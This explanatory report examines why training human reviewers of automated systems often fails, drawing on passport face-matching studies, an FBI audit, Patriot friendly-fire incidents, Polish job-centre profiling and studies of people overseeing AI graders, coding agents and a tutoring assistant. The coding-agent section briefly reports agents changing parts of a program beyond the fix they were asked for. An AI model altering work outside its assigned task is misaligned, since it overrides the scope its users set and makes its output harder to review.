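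The examiners scored 21 points higher than the officers (95% interval about 7 to 35). They picked the wrong person less often, but when the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as the other groups to answer that nobody matched.

Officers do better when the person is standing in front of them, but still miss some impostors. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* that officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person presenting them.

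Officers probably miss more matches at work than they did in the test, because real matches are rare. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer who checks 60 lists a day will see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. White and colleagues suggest measuring errors at work by inserting known matches (seeded cases) into the lists.

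### Explanations for the examiners' advantage

The examiners had taken more training than the officers, which may explain their higher accuracy, but there are other possible explanations. The passport office did not formally select its examiners, but people who were good with faces may have chosen the work or stayed in it longer. Examiners also discuss cases with other specialists and receive feedback, which could have taught them more than any course. Length of service doesn't seem to explain the difference. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85% and were unrelated to years in the job in either group, although seven examiners are too few to rule out a connection.

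Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested four courses that police forces and government agencies used. Before and after the training, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person.

| Course | Trainees | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses of about an hour | 60 students | 30 students who took a workplace safety course | No improvement on any of three tests |
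| Half a day in person | 204 agency staff | 42 online participants who took a course on resolving conflicts | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Three days in person | 32 police officers and civilian staff | 20 students who took face-comparison lessons already known to be ineffective | Small improvements on two tests, none on images like those in casework |

The half-day course result is the most relevant to employers, because the trainees were real staff with an average of seven years in the job. Their test results were between 5 and 14 times more likely if the course had no effect than if it had one. Even so, 93% of them believed their accuracy had improved.

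Half of these trainees had taken a similar course before, which could have hidden a benefit for beginners, but Towler and colleagues found no improvement among first-time trainees either. The comparison groups for the half-day and three-day courses came from different populations, so those comparisons are weaker than a randomised trial, though they would probably still have shown a large benefit.

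After the three-day course, trainees scored 72% on image pairs like those in casework, and the untrained students scored 71%. These pairs included a poor-quality image, such as a security camera still, which may not have had enough detail for the feature-by-feature method the course taught.

Training in the underlying task may protect reviewers better than training about AI, but these results suggest that a short course will not necessarily improve the underlying skill. The intelligence analysts who got better at spotting AI-generated images after half an hour may have benefited more from a short lesson because they were looking for flaws that could be named, whereas two photographs of the same face can differ in almost any respect.

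Examiners' own training is longer and more rigorous than any of the courses tested, and senior colleagues mentor them on the job, so it may work even though the short courses don't. Towler and colleagues point out that examiners in earlier studies had less trouble than novices with upside-down faces and drew more information from individual features. They doubt that talent or motivation alone would produce these differences. This supports the idea that examiners improve on the job, but only a study that followed them from their first day could show whether their scores rose.

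An agency doesn't need to settle this question before it follows White and colleagues' recommendation to test staff and give the work to those who do well. *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, a later paper on the same Australian task, examines which staff should check the lists and how best to select them.

### Training that few FBI users completed

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, reported in 2023 that only 10 of the 196 FBI staff who had accessed a particular face recognition service had completed face recognition training. FBI officials had told key internal stakeholders that certain staff had to take training, but in practice the bureau only recommended it. The bureau told GAO that it intended to make training compulsory.

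GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reports that all seven law enforcement agencies in the review, including the FBI, started using facial recognition services without requiring training, and only two required it by April 2023.

If the training had raised the ten trained users' accuracy by 10 percentage points, the average across all 196 users would have risen by only half a point. An evaluator would therefore have to check who completed a course before judging whether it worked. The audit doesn't show that the other 186 made more mistakes than the ten who trained, and the Australian and British results give little reason to assume that a short course would have helped them.

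### The Patriot friendly-fire incidents

Patriot is a highly automated American air defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes the incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures (CNAS, 2017).

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that investigators found the operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats despite noticing that some displays were wrong. The paper separates weak automation bias, in which people don't look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about it and follow the system anyway. A course that teaches crews to check their displays addresses only the weak form. Crews who already doubt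 their displays also need to know what they are allowed to do about it.

An Army board of inquiry called for another look at how much expertise people need to operate such lethal systems. In early 2004, an Army Research Laboratory team began studying the incidents at the request of Michael Vane, the general then in charge of air defence artillery. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Vane was worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", concerns the team had yet to test. The team spent most of that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot training and operations.

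John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, led the Army's internal effort and later described the experience in *Patriot Wars*, a paper for CNAS (Hawley, 2017). Hawley had more than 35 years' experience of Army air defence systems and was unusually well informed, but was judging the programme from inside it. The paper's lessons from Patriot concern the initial concept for a system and the rigour of its testing, as well as the training of its crews.

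The Army eventually got new training material. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making With the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, which appeared more than a decade after the incidents, describes a desktop module meant to improve launch crews' decisions, especially those of less experienced members. The module's developers report validating it. Such a module can be tested on simulated decisions, but that would not show whether crews trained on it shoot down fewer friendly aircraft.

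Later wars could hardly show whether the training worked either. Even if it had no effect and a campaign the size of the 2003 invasion produced two such incidents on average, about one campaign in seven would have none by chance. If the Army had also changed the software or the rules for opening fire in the meantime, nobody could tell which change had reduced the incidents.

### Job-seeker profiling in Poland

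Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The software scored 24 items, of which eight came from existing records and the rest were filled in by a counsellor during an interview. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, reports that 2% of people received the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. In practice, most people with the third profile were offered no support. They had no right to appeal, so they depended on the counsellor to correct a mistake.

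Counsellors could change any profile but rarely did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite labour ministry figures that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Nearly half the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many evidently knew how.

The procedure made changing a profile slow and risky. Counsellors had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and an on-screen message reminded them that the system recorded every change. In 2014, each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and interviews that December averaged 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds per question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.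 The EDPS makes the more general point that people may hesitate to override a system in case it turns out to have been right.

The ministry's training material gave counsellors little help in finding the software's mistakes. In it, the ministry told them they could change a profile if a person's attitude didn't match the person's answers, and presented unemployed people as likely to lie to get more help. A counsellor who believed this would look for dishonest applicants rather than people the software had misjudged. This fits the trainer's warning, mentioned in the Dutch guidance, against correcting profiles.

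Counsellors also had to fit people's circumstances to unclear questions. The form offered 22 answers to a question about obstacles to finding work, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. Some counsellors recorded homelessness as "too much competition" or as a health problem. Others made sure that homeless people were put in the third profile whatever their score.

The override rate therefore missed much of what counsellors decided. A counsellor who chose answers that led to the profile they wanted had no need to override it, and the case would appear as agreement in the ministry's statistics. The 0.58% rate is good evidence that counsellors seldom objected officially, but we can infer little from it about how much they deferred to the software.

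Changing a profile might not have solved the problem. According to *Pięć lat profilowania pomocy* ("Five years of profiling assistance"), job centre staff said that profiling kept them from acting effectively because each profile allowed only a fixed set of measures. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use, and the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

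### When a good course is wasted

Poland's experience shows that giving reviewers some training and permission to override decisions doesn't guarantee that they will use that permission. It can't show how much difference better training would have made, because no comparable group of counsellors received it. Counsellors had heavy caseloads and rarely overrode decisions, but the evidence that the caseloads caused the low override rate comes mainly from what staff told researchers. Comparing override rates in offices with light and heavy caseloads would test this explanation more directly.

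Cases of this kind are also unrepresentative. Friendly fire leads to an inquiry, and a system that a constitutional court rules against attracts researchers. Few people write about an office where reviewers catch most errors. These cases therefore can't show how often review fails, but they help identify what has to be in place before training can help.

For a reviewer to correct an error, three things have to happen. They must examine the file, notice the error and act on it:

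errors corrected = errors present × share of files examined × share of errors noticed × share acted on

Suppose a benefits system makes 100 errors, spread evenly over the files. Officers have time to examine a fifth of the files properly. They notice half the errors in those files but correct only half of these, because each override means extra paperwork and a risk of blame. In total, they correct five errors. A training course raises the share of errors they notice from 50% to 80%. The table compares the course's effect in this office with its effect in one where officers have twice as much time and correct every error they notice.

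| Office | Errors corrected before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Little time, overrides discouraged | 5 | 8 |
| Twice the time, overrides encouraged | 20 | 32 |

After the same excellent course, officers correct three more errors in the first office and 12 more in the second. The first office would gain more from changing its working conditions alone than from the course alone. If officers had no time to examine files, or never dared to object, the course would achieve nothing.

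Case reports can show that one of these shares is close to zero. Jovchevski and colleagues say that errors caused by an unreasonable workload don't count as automation bias. The label matters because an agency that attributes these errors to its officers' psychology will probably send them on a course, when the remedy is to give each of them fewer files.

### What people who oversee AI say limits them

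In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, the same time many Polish counsellors had for a question. They often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on points that the AI was likely to have awarded wrongly. A course could help reviewers use the 15 seconds better by teaching them where to look, but it would not give them more time.

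The participants also wanted to know exactly what their role was, to contribute something meaningful and to exchange views with other overseers. The workshops used an artificial task, so they are better evidence of what people expect to need than of what limits them after a year in the job.

Software developers have more experience of such work. In the summer of 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers who regularly used AI agents to write code (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers found the code hard to review because there was so much of it and they had not written it. An agent asked to fix a mistake might also change other parts of the program, so they felt they had to review everything again.

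Many of the developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues had found shortcuts. Some assumed that an agent had done what its plan described, and others treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They rarely watched the agents work. The developers were chosen because they were likely to understand the technology's limits, so lack of knowledge probably does not explain the shortcuts, and telling them that agents make mistakes would teach them nothing new.

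Some developers did check closely, especially when adding code to a large existing system. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on this developer to know how the code worked. Others let agents work almost freely on prototypes. The developers matched their effort to how serious a mistake would be, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's model do. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and nobody measured how many errors the developers missed, so the interviews can't show whether they judged the risks well.

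The longest of these studies, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five of the students' conversations with the assistant every week and comment on its behaviour. The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

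The tutors had enough freedom and generally found the workload manageable. Their main complaints were that the conversations were repetitive and that they couldn't see whether their comments made any difference. One tutor said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before using them, so they changed the assistant only once, in week nine.

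From week nine, the tutors could also choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other and receive feedback on their comments. They liked choosing and sharing, and in the questionnaires most of them reported feeling more competent than before, but they still doubted that their work had any effect. These ratings are weak evidence because they come from eight people who used the new design for only about three weeks. Feeling more competent also doesn't prove that the tutors caught more errors, as shown by the face-comparison course, which satisfied 93% of its trainees.

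The tutors' other complaint, that nobody had told them exactly how the assistant should behave, is harder to solve with a better screen. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and called for the opposite in another. Several asked for common guidance so that their judgements would be fair. Faas and colleagues argue that the teaching team has to choose the standard, since software can only display it or show tutors where they disagree. Trainers would need that standard too, because they can't mark a tutor's practice answers until someone has decided how much help the assistant should give a student.
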